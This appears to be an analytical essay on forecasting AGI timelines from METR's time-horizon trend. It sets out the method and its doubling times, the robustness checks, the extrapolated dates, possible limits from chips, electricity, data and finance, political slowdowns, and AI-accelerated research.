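Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has five steps.

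1. Choose the tasks. The first set had 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score every one. Picking out the right kind of file from a list of four takes a person about three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a financial testing tool run thirty times faster takes eight hours.
2. Time skilled people on them. METR's contractors, who had about five years of relevant experience on average, made more than 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks without usable attempts, the researchers estimated the time.
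3. Run the models. Each model tries each task about eight times, with the same tools as the people.
4. Fit a curve of success against task length.
5. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve in the fourth step has the formula

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly 50%. For a model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.86, which is typical of the 2025 results, the formula gives an 80% chance on a 24-minute task and a 20% chance on a ten-hour task. Similar tasks count for less in the fit, so that a large group of near-copies cannot dominate it.

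METR then plots each model's horizon against its release date on a scale where equal steps represent equal multiples, so a constant doubling time appears as a straight line.

The result is the amount of human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, as one of the method's main authors explains in a note for METR (2026). People often misread it as the time an AI can work without help, but AI usually finishes much sooner than a person would. The success rate also varies between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

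### From two seconds to 27 hours

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Best public model in METR's latest update | By November 2026 | 27 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days (about seven months) since 2019, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. They put little confidence in this faster rate because it depended on so few models. But ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated a similar doubling time of about 135 days for the first part of 2025.

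*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year.

These results allow a simple test of the 2025 extrapolations. Starting from o3's 110 minutes, the trend based on six years of data (doubling every 207 days) gives about 13 hours for November 2026, half the real figure. The trend based on a few recent models (doubling every 143 days) gives 31 hours, which is close.

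The same arithmetic gives some reason for caution about the 3.6-month doubling time. Going from 110 minutes to 27 hours takes 3.9 doublings, and 19 months passed between o3's release and the update, so each doubling took nearly five months on average. Progress may have sped up within that period, but METR also changed its tasks, so the two horizons are not strictly comparable.

METR has had to keep replacing its tasks because models solve them. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, METR's updated figure for the older set. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the best models had nearly exhausted the larger set too. From May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

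The November update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse when the work required judgement. The 27-hour figure covers only tasks with checkable answers.

### How well the trend survives checking

The growth rate is more reliable than any single model's horizon. If METR chose tasks that suit AI unusually well, its estimate of every model's horizon would be too long, but the estimated growth rate would barely change.

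ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by allowing for errors in the human times. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, although it may come from one or two people and excludes failed attempts. Every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, because tasks that some people fail are harder than the successful times suggest. A consistent timing error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

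ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows.

The estimates also depend on how the curve is fitted. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake that had changed its estimates by up to 20%, and found that results become more sensitive to fitting choices as models solve more of the tasks.

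Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the more basic assumption that multiplying a task's length by ten always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated difficulty from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

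Leading models passed through the range where longer tasks aren't much harder in 2023 and 2024, so the chart probably overstates progress in those years. That doesn't explain the rapid growth since then, which happened at lengths where longer tasks are harder.

### Working out the dates

If each doubling takes d months, the wait until the horizon reaches a target is

wait = d × log₂(target ÷ present horizon)

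A working month is 167 hours, which is 6.2 times the present horizon of 27 hours, so the horizon has to double about 2.6 times (log₂ 6.2). At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes nine and a half months from November 2026. A working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away, or about 22 months. The table also gives results for a 40-year career and, to show how the curves behave, for a task of a million working years.

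| Task length | Doublings needed | 7 months per doubling | 3.6 months per doubling | 3.6 months at first, then 10% less each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 2.6 | Mid-2028 | September 2027 | August 2027 |
| Working year | 6.2 | Mid-2030 | Autumn 2028 | April 2028 |
| 40-year career | 11.5 | August 2033 | May 2030 | End of 2028 |
| A million working years | 26.1 | Early 2042 | September 2034 | September 2029 |

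If task length keeps doubling in just under five months, as it did between o3 and the latest models, it would reach a working month around the end of 2027 and a working year in mid-2029. I counted all these dates from METR's November update. The best model came out before that update, so strictly the dates should be earlier by the time between the two.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person a month of work by about mid-2029, with an 80% range about two years wide. They said that if the faster trend of 2024–2025 continued, the most likely date would be 2027 or even late 2026. They also warned that the range left out their largest sources of doubt, which were whether the trend would change and whether it applied to real work.

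Other published ranges have the same limitation. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the software business, extends METR's trend to the same two targets, redrawing the sample of models 10,000 times to produce a range of dates for each. These ranges show how much the dates depend on which models are in the data, but they leave out errors in the tasks. The paper describes its dates as what would follow if the trend continued, not as a forecast of when AI will replace software products.

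The forecast date depends far more on the doubling time than on the starting point. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, whose 39-minute horizon was eight doublings short of a working month. At their historical rate, those doublings would take 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, reaching a month would take 0.6 years longer, but if each doubling took twice as long, it would take 4.8 years longer.

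### When each doubling takes less time than the last

The last column of the table assumes that progress keeps speeding up. The first doubling takes 3.6 months, the second 3.24, the third 2.92, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is then

T = 3.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 36 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero but never reaches it, so T never reaches 36 months. Under this assumption, the horizon passes every finite length, including the million working years, before the end of November 2029. With ordinary exponential growth, the horizon also passes every length eventually, but there is no date by which it has passed them all.

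Kwa and colleagues point out that an AGI that succeeds at least 50% of the time on every task human experts can do has an infinite 50% horizon by definition, because no task is too long for it. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if AGI ever arrives, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

The acceleration doesn't have to be gradual, and it may not have begun yet. A horizon could double at a steady rate for years and then rise sharply when researchers find a way to add a missing ability. Even a system with an infinite horizon could still fail at anything people also fail at.

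Doubling times seem to be getting shorter. ryan_greenblatt estimates that the doubling time was about 210 days over the long run, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and the 3.6-month figure is about 110 days. The best horizon was about 18 minutes in mid-2024, and it doubled six or seven times between then and November 2026. If the doubling time fell smoothly from 185 to 110 days over that period, each doubling took about 8% less time than the one before, which is close to the 10% in the example.

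But a single jump to a faster rate would produce similar figures. Since 2024, companies have used reinforcement learning to train models to carry out long series of actions. Kwa and colleagues noted that this could be a one-time boost, after which growth would slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January 2026 data, likewise forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training made up a sizable share of compute spending. The November update showed no slowdown, but the forecast period doesn't end for another year.

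Another possible cause is AI that helps with AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if such gains compounded.

Earlier tests of whether growth is faster than exponential have had mixed results. METR fitted a hyperbola to its data up to early 2025, and the fit was poor. But in a simple hyperbola each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the poor fit is only weak evidence against a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

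The *AI 2027* scenario used a gentler accelerating curve, which reached four-hour tasks at 80% success by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes in August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called the result strong evidence against the curve. Models missed the four-hour mark that year, but they had passed three hours by April 2026, much sooner than a seven-month doubling time would have allowed.

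Small errors in the estimated rate of acceleration greatly change long-range forecasts. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 72 months, in late 2032. If each takes 1% less, that happens after 30 years. Yet the predicted date for reaching tasks that take a working month differs by less than one month between 10% acceleration and none. Data from the next year will therefore barely distinguish between curves that diverge widely in the 2030s. This is also why Kwa and colleagues declined to fit a more flexible curve, which would have followed the noise in data from only 12 leading models.

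### What the known errors cost in months

The formula for the wait also gives the delay implied by an objection to METR's figure. If the horizon for the work someone cares about is k times shorter than that figure, the date is later by d × log₂(k). With a doubling time d of 3.6 months, a horizon ten times shorter delays the date by about one year.

| Objection | Horizon shorter by | Delay at 3.6 months | Delay at 7 months |
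|---|---|---|---|
| The work needs 80% success | About 5 times | 8 months | 16 months |
| The comparison should be with people who know the code | 5–18 times | 8–15 months | 16–29 months |
| The work involves using a computer by sight | 40–100 times | 19–24 months | 37–47 months |

These delays hold only if the horizon for the harder kind of work grows at the same rate. If it grows more slowly, the gap widens every year.

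**Reliability.** A 50% success rate is useful when somebody can easily check the result, for example by running a program's tests, but an assistant that silently gets half its assignments wrong is not much use unsupervised. In the 2025 data, horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, though they doubled at almost the same rate (every 204 days). With a fivefold gap, a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would be about five and a half hours at 80%.

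Most employers would want more than 80% reliability. If the curve kept the same shape, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of about eight minutes. METR replies that nobody can measure horizons at such high reliability properly yet, because it would take very many short tasks, and a few faulty ones would distort the result. METR expects these horizons to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%, which resemble each other.

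Human professionals don't finish every eight-hour task correctly on the first try, so the comparison with people is less unfavorable than it looks. On the longer tasks in the 2025 set, METR's skilled contractors succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, or 51%. They might have done better in a real job, because METR encouraged them to give up if a task was taking too long and they had no colleagues to ask.

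METR's contractors were seeing each task for the first time and had no prior knowledge of the project. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real repairs to METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. The models' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted and were well below what the maintainers' times predicted.

One repair involved writing simple comments in ten files. It took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half, and the models failed in all 30 attempts. The contractors struggled because they did not know the tools. That was not the models' problem; they failed because they could not handle the wider context of the project.

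METR accepts this objection and recommends reading a two-hour horizon as two hours of work by a new hire, not an experienced employee. The objection matters less for work that people do as outsiders, such as short contracts, and most for jobs where an employee's value comes from years of familiarity.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared results on benchmarks for other kinds of work. Models' horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, but were growing at a similar rate. The horizon for self-driving doubled only about 0.6 times a year, a rate at which 6.2 doublings would take ten years instead of two. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, and expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

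Even within AI research, ordinary work may be very different from METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. At the current doubling rate, gaps of that size would delay the forecast date by about a year and a half. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicts. This is more serious, because a slower growth rate delays the date far more than a lower starting point does.

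**Running out of hard tasks.** Measuring a long horizon requires tasks of that length and people willing to do them. Kwa and colleagues value an engineer's time at about $144 an hour. At that rate, each attempt would cost about $24,000 for a task that takes a working month and $287,000 for one that takes a working year, and half of the attempts might fail. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January 2026 set that last eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

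*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written by a METR employee early in 2026, guessed that horizons on tasks of this kind would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, but doubted that METR could build tests to show it. The measured 27 hours could mean that the guess was much too high, or that the new tasks are harder for their length than the old ones. At the recent pace, going from 27 to 100 hours would take less than seven months. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people whom METR tests on coding and optimisation, so human times may soon stop being a practical measure for such work.

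### Which length would be AGI?

METR chose the working month partly because of a proposal by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo defines a "one-month AGI" as a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month to do the same task. He argues that such a system would surpass people at writing large programs, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. METR also chose a month because new employees often take about that long to learn enough to be useful. An AI that can handle a month-long task might learn a job the same way, which would weaken the objection about familiarity with a project.

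Ngo's definition covers all intellectual tasks, while METR's horizon covers software and research tasks at 50% success. Kwa and colleagues say they are forecasting a one-month horizon on software, not a one-month AGI. A model could reach the one-month horizon of 167 hours in September 2027 and still be unable to run a sales team for a month.

A longer target isn't obviously better. METR treats work as a single task only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks. Much of an employee's work in a year can probably be split in a similar way, and an AI with a horizon of a week or a month might manage most of it if a person or another AI handed out the pieces. Founding a company or developing a new theory is harder to split, because each step depends on what went wrong before. Perhaps only a few professions need the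 longer horizon, but a definition such as LEAP's includes every desk job, so AGI wouldn't arrive by that definition until AI could do those jobs too.

The choice of target and corrections can move the date by years even if the trend never changes. Someone who thinks AGI requires only a one-month horizon on software at 50% success would forecast September 2027. Someone who thinks it requires a horizon of one working year at 80% success, in a type of work where horizons are 100 times shorter, would have to wait for about 15 doublings. They would forecast mid-2031 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or autumn 2035 if it takes seven months.

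## Looking for limits that could stop the trend

A forecast that extends today's trends to 2030 or beyond assumes that companies can keep getting the chips, electricity, data and money those trends depend on. These inputs are easier to investigate than intelligence, because there are public records of factories, power stations and company finances.

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest model would need about 2 × 10²⁹ elementary calculations to train by 2030, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4. The analysis estimated the largest training run that each possible limit would allow.

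| Possible limit | Largest training run in 2030, compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Electricity, using several sites | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chip production | 5,000 to 300,000 times |
| Training data | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Delays between steps that must happen in order | 150,000 to 5 million times |

Growth to 10,000 times GPT-4 therefore looked feasible, with electricity likely to run short first and chips second. The analysis largely set aside whether anyone would pay for it. Epoch AI's September 2025 follow-up, *AI in 2030*, also found that the trends could continue to 2030. It lists a change in investors' mood, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown.

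The 2024 analysis projected about 30 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity for AI in American data centres by 2030. Companies have since planned to build far more. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, calculates that capacity could reach 100 GW by then if the current trend continues.

### Chips

An AI chip combines logic circuits, which do the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies them with data. Manufacturers join the two in a process called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging limited chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and memory ran short instead. The three main memory suppliers have sold almost everything they can make, and the shortage will probably last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly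 offered to pay for new production lines.

Logic circuits will probably be the next constraint. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 11% of the world's most advanced logic production in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. Once AI uses most of the supply, growth will depend on new factories and on the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the most advanced machines, according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure*. Wiblin says the number in operation grows by only 20% a year.

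A rough calculation shows when that slow growth would begin to limit AI computing. New AI computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year. If each year the number of machines grows by 20% and better designs get 30% more computing from the same amount of silicon, AI's share of advanced production must grow by a factor of 2.5 ÷ (1.2 × 1.3), or about 1.6, every year to keep up. Starting from 11% in 2025, that share would reach 100% in about 2030. In practice, the limit would take effect sooner, because phones and computers need some of the chips.

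*Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes drawing on an interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, gives a similar date. It forecasts that chip-printing machines will become the main constraint between 2028 and 2030, and that ASML, which makes them, will raise its output from about 70 a year to about 100. The constraint could arrive later if ASML expands faster. Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence* reports that the company plans to raise its capacity by about 30% in 2027.

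Customers may notice a shortage well before then. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the amount of text the world's AI chips can produce grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. The demand figure is uncertain, but such a gap would raise the price of the best models and push ordinary users towards smaller ones. Companies would also have more reason to make their models efficient, which would offset part of the shortage.

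### Electricity and data centre sites

AI computing used tens of gigawatts (GW) worldwide in mid-2026, about as much as New York state uses at peak demand, according to Ostrovsky. Data centres' power needs roughly double every year. At 100 GW, American AI data centres would use almost as much electricity as all of the country's industry, which averaged 120 GW in 2025.

The American grid cannot grow that fast. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, expect yearly data-centre additions to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW by 2030. The grid gains barely 15 GW a year of capacity that operators can count on when demand is highest, and factories and households need some of that. Solar farms add more nominal capacity, but they all produce at about the same hours and contribute little after sunset. A new gas turbine takes three to four years to arrive, up from about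 18 months. On these figures, the grid's spare capacity runs out by 2027.

Grid operators are worried too. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* reports that the operator of the main Texas grid forecasts a power shortfall in summer 2028. PJM, which operates the country's largest grid, could not buy enough future capacity in 2025 to meet projected demand.

Companies can get around the grid by generating electricity on site, usually from gas. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days this way. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site power to supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028. On-site power has become more practical because AI companies now tolerate more interruptions. Meta aims to keep many of its new AI sites running 99% of the time, and these sites have no backup generators. But SemiAnalysis describes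 on-site power projects hampered by late gas pipelines and labour shortages, and some that failed.

Ostrovsky thinks the electricity supply will probably keep up, mainly because power costs little compared with chips. A company that has paid billions for chips will pay a high price for electricity rather than leave them idle. Data centres could also partly shut down at peak times. If this cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, the existing grid could supply another 76 GW. The engineering is difficult, and few data centres do this yet.

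The power available at a single site limits training less than it once did, because companies can connect several data centres and train one model across all of them. A leading training run might need 10 GW by 2030, while the largest American power plant can produce about 7 GW.

Construction time is a harder problem. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a typical lead time of one to two years for a cluster of about 100,000 chips, and describes a Meta site of more than 1.5 GW that would take four to five years. As sites get bigger, companies have to commit more money earlier, before they know how good the models will be or whether customers will want them. Shortages of power and sites therefore look more likely to delay projects by a year or two than to stop growth.

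### Training data

Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI estimates that people have written between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens of public text. Training sets have grown 2.7-fold a year, and at that rate the largest could include all of this text before 2030.

Images, audio and video might increase the supply of training data tenfold, but if data use grows 2.7-fold a year, that would last only another 2.3 years. It is also unclear how much a model learns about law or engineering from video.

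Synthetic data, which AI models produce themselves, could last much longer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on tens of millions of tokens of human-supplied problems, and the model generated trillions of tokens during reinforcement learning on them. Other large companies can also generate text on this scale. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion tokens a day for customers, or roughly 36 trillion a year.

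Synthetic data works best when a computer can check the answer. Otherwise another model has to judge the result, and its mistakes can end up in the training data. A model may also be unable to generate good examples of something it has never learned to do. A shortage of human data is therefore unlikely to stop AI from improving at mathematics, but it could hold back progress in fields where good work is hard to recognise. Epoch AI expects synthetic data and other media to provide enough training data until 2030.

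### Money

In February 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $650 billion of capital spending for the year, up from $359 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). Capital spending pays for long-lasting assets, which for these companies are now mostly data centres and chips. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output.

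The largest technology companies have so far paid for most of this out of their profits, but that is becoming harder. Epoch AI calculates that capital spending at five of them has grown by about 70% a year since 2023, while the cash from their businesses has grown by about 23%. If those trends continue, their combined capital spending will exceed that cash in the third quarter of 2026. To keep increasing their spending after that, the companies as a group would have to borrow, use their savings or issue new shares.

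AI revenue is growing much faster than spending, though from a smaller base. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026. Wiblin expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to pass $200 billion by the end of the year.

How much revenue would be enough depends on how long the equipment lasts and what return investors want. Suppose they put in $600 billion, the equipment lasts five years and they want 8.5% a year, the rate that some lenders to an Anthropic project received. The yearly repayment is

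600 × 0.085 / (1 − 1.085⁻⁵) ≈ $152 billion

That covers one year's purchases. If companies spend $600 billion every year, they will eventually have five years' worth of equipment in use at once, and it will have to earn about $760 billion a year before paying for electricity and staff. Wiblin's simpler rule is that $600 billion of yearly spending needs about $600 billion of yearly revenue. Either figure is at least three times what OpenAI and Anthropic were likely to earn, although some of the equipment brings in money in other ways, such as by improving advertising on Google and Facebook.

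Lenders have been willing to bet on future revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, and Google agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if the payments stop. In the chip deal, the largest group of lenders with this protection accepted 5.75% interest, while those without it received 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

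The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that one gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion, and puts the total investment needed by 2030 at almost $7 trillion. The two views may apply to different periods, since lenders who can supply tens of billions for one company may be unable to supply trillions for the whole industry. The guarantees also concentrate risk, because if demand for AI fell sharply, Broadcom and Google would both lose sales and have to pay their customers' debts.

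### How long spending could keep tripling

The cost of training the leading models has more than tripled every year, and their developers can still grow faster than the industry as a whole for a while. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. If they began with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's supply tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep up their pace only if the whole industry's spending grew much faster than it does now.

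The table compares hypothetical spending that triples every year from $600 billion in 2026 with growth of 70% a year. The last column gives the average of analysts' forecasts for the largest technology companies, from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which starts from a higher figure.

| Year | Tripling every year | Growing 70% a year | Analysts' forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
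| 2026 | $0.6 trillion | $0.6 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.8 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 2028 | $5.4 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 2029 | $16.2 trillion | $2.9 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 2030 | $48.6 trillion | $5.0 trillion | $1.2 trillion |

A tenth of world output is roughly $11 trillion a year. If spending tripled every year, it would pass that level in 2029 and exceed 40% of world output in 2030. If it grew 70% a year, it would pass a tenth in 2032. Analysts instead forecast almost no growth in spending after 2027.

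Anyone whose forecast relies on rapid growth in compute after about 2029 therefore has to explain who will pay for it. One possible answer is that AI will have made the world economy much larger by then. *AI in 2030* cites an economic model in which investors would put more than a tenth of world output into AI if they expected one large training run to automate all work. That would be a good reason to expect continued growth, but only if AI were already close to AGI, so a forecaster who expects AGI in 2040 cannot use it to justify fast growth in the early 2030s.

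Many of the dates extrapolated from METR's time horizons have this weakness. If horizons double every seven months, they reach the length of a 40-year career in August 2033, several years after the growth in spending is likely to have slowed.

### What happens when a limit binds

Progress would continue after spending stopped growing. Companies would still buy new chips every year, and the chips would still improve. Companies could also use the compute they had to train new models and look for better methods. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect AI progress to stop in 2029, even if growth in compute slows sharply.

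The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough idea of the slowdown. If spending stayed flat, compute for training might grow only as fast as chips improve, about 1.49-fold a year. If all progress on the index came from compute, the index would then rise by about 3.5 points a year instead of 14. Better methods would make it rise faster, although finding them also takes compute.

Suppose the index rises by 14 points a year until the end of 2030 and by 3.5 points a year afterwards. One forecaster thinks AGI needs 0 to 100 more points than the best model has at the end of 2026, with every number in that range equally likely. Another thinks it needs 40 to 240 more.

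| | AGI needs 0–100 more points | AGI needs 40–240 more points |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | 56% | 8% |
| Chance in each later year | 3.5% | 1.75% |
| Median date with the slowdown | Mid-2030 | End of 2054 |
| Median date without it | Mid-2030 | End of 2036 |

The slowdown doesn't change the first forecaster's median, but it moves the second's by 18 years. It also changes the shape of the first forecast. More than half of the probability falls in the four years before 2031, and the rest is spread thinly over the next twelve or thirteen years.

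Forecasters who expect a slowdown around 2030 therefore tend to put much of their probability either before that date or long after it. If rapid growth in compute is enough to produce AGI, it will probably do so while the growth lasts; otherwise, the remaining progress will take much longer. A median can hide this pattern. Someone who gives AGI a 45% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2034 has a median of 2034, but considers each of the next few years much more likely than 2034.

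The change would probably be more gradual than in this example, because shortages of memory, power, printing machines and money will affect different companies at different times.

### Deliberate slowdowns

People could also slow AI on purpose, even if chips and money were plentiful. Such a slowdown would depend on politics, so it is hard to predict from trends in compute and benchmark scores.

On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). A local ban usually moves a project elsewhere, and developers already favour Texas for on-site gas power because permits are easier to get there. Bans would affect data-centre construction nationally much more if they spread to the states with the most available land and power.

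People inside the companies have also asked for a slower pace. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies, calls for an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools needed to manage the speed of AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, with support from Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk.

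In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block risky training. It would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a company produced such a model every six months and made no progress while waiting, each cycle would take eight or nine months. Three years of progress would then take four to four and a half. That delay matters much more to someone who expects AGI in 2028 than to someone who expects it in 2050. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, criticized the proposal as "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it is supposed to control.

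Many forecasts leave out the possibility of interruptions such as new laws or public opposition. Lifland and colleagues' dates and the survey dates for high-level machine intelligence both assume no major interruption, and extrapolations of METR's time horizons continue the past rate. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis covered only what was technically feasible. LEAP's question has no such condition, so its panellists should already have allowed for these interruptions.

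Anyone comparing these forecasts should convert them to the same basis. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by 2030 if nobody intervenes. A reader who sees a 25% chance of a slowdown strong enough to cut that to 20% should use

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

The two parts of this calculation are connected, because governments are more likely to step in if AI is advancing quickly or has caused serious accidents. Deliberate delay is therefore most likely when AGI would otherwise arrive early, so adjusting the probability of early arrival by the average chance of a slowdown will tend to leave it too high.

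## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

Shortages of chips, power and money limit how much compute AI companies can buy. How capable an AI they can build with that compute depends on their researchers, and AI now does part of the researchers' work. If AI helps people find better methods, and those methods produce better AI, progress could speed up even while growth in spending slows. AI companies call this recursive self-improvement. I. J. Good called the extreme case an intelligence explosion. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would also be better than people at designing machines.

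### When feedback makes progress accelerate

AI can help with research without making progress accelerate, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose researchers double the ability they get from a given amount of compute. The better AI then multiplies total research effort by a, but the next doubling needs b times as much effort as the last one did. So

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × (b ÷ a)

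If a is larger than b, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If b is larger, progress slows even though AI helps more every year. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Effort available grows by (a) | Effort needed grows by (b) | Time for four doublings | Time for eight doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 33 months | 43 months |
| 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 48 months | 96 months |
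| 1.5 times | 2 times | 78 months | 27 years |

Both numbers are hard to measure, partly because companies keep their experiments secret. In a paper that METR presented in July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham model whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

A shortage of compute keeps *a* low, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple rule in which labour and compute for experiments are equally important, so progress in methods is proportional to √(labour × compute). If AI makes researchers ten times as fast and their compute stays the same, they find improvements only about three times as fast.

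### The parts of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project simulates this loop many times with different assumptions. Its AI Futures Model, which Lifland and colleagues updated in August 2026, has five main parts:

- Coding combines the work of human programmers and AI agents. As AI improves, the share of coding tasks it can do rises along an S-curve until it can do all of them.
- Experiments need both code and compute, so a shortage of either holds them back.
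- Research taste is the skill of choosing which experiments to run. The forecasters think the best researchers' taste is worth about four times as much as the median researcher's.
- Training takes time, and a better method helps only after the company has trained a new model with it.
- Effective compute measures the new model's ability. It is training compute multiplied by the savings from better methods.

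A model with more effective compute does more of the coding and has better research taste, which starts the next round.

The simulation also requires an estimate of how capable AI must be to count as an automated coder. The original version used METR's time horizons, but nobody knows which horizon is long enough. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), for example, explains that Kokotajlo cut his requirement in April from three years of work at 80% success to one year because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

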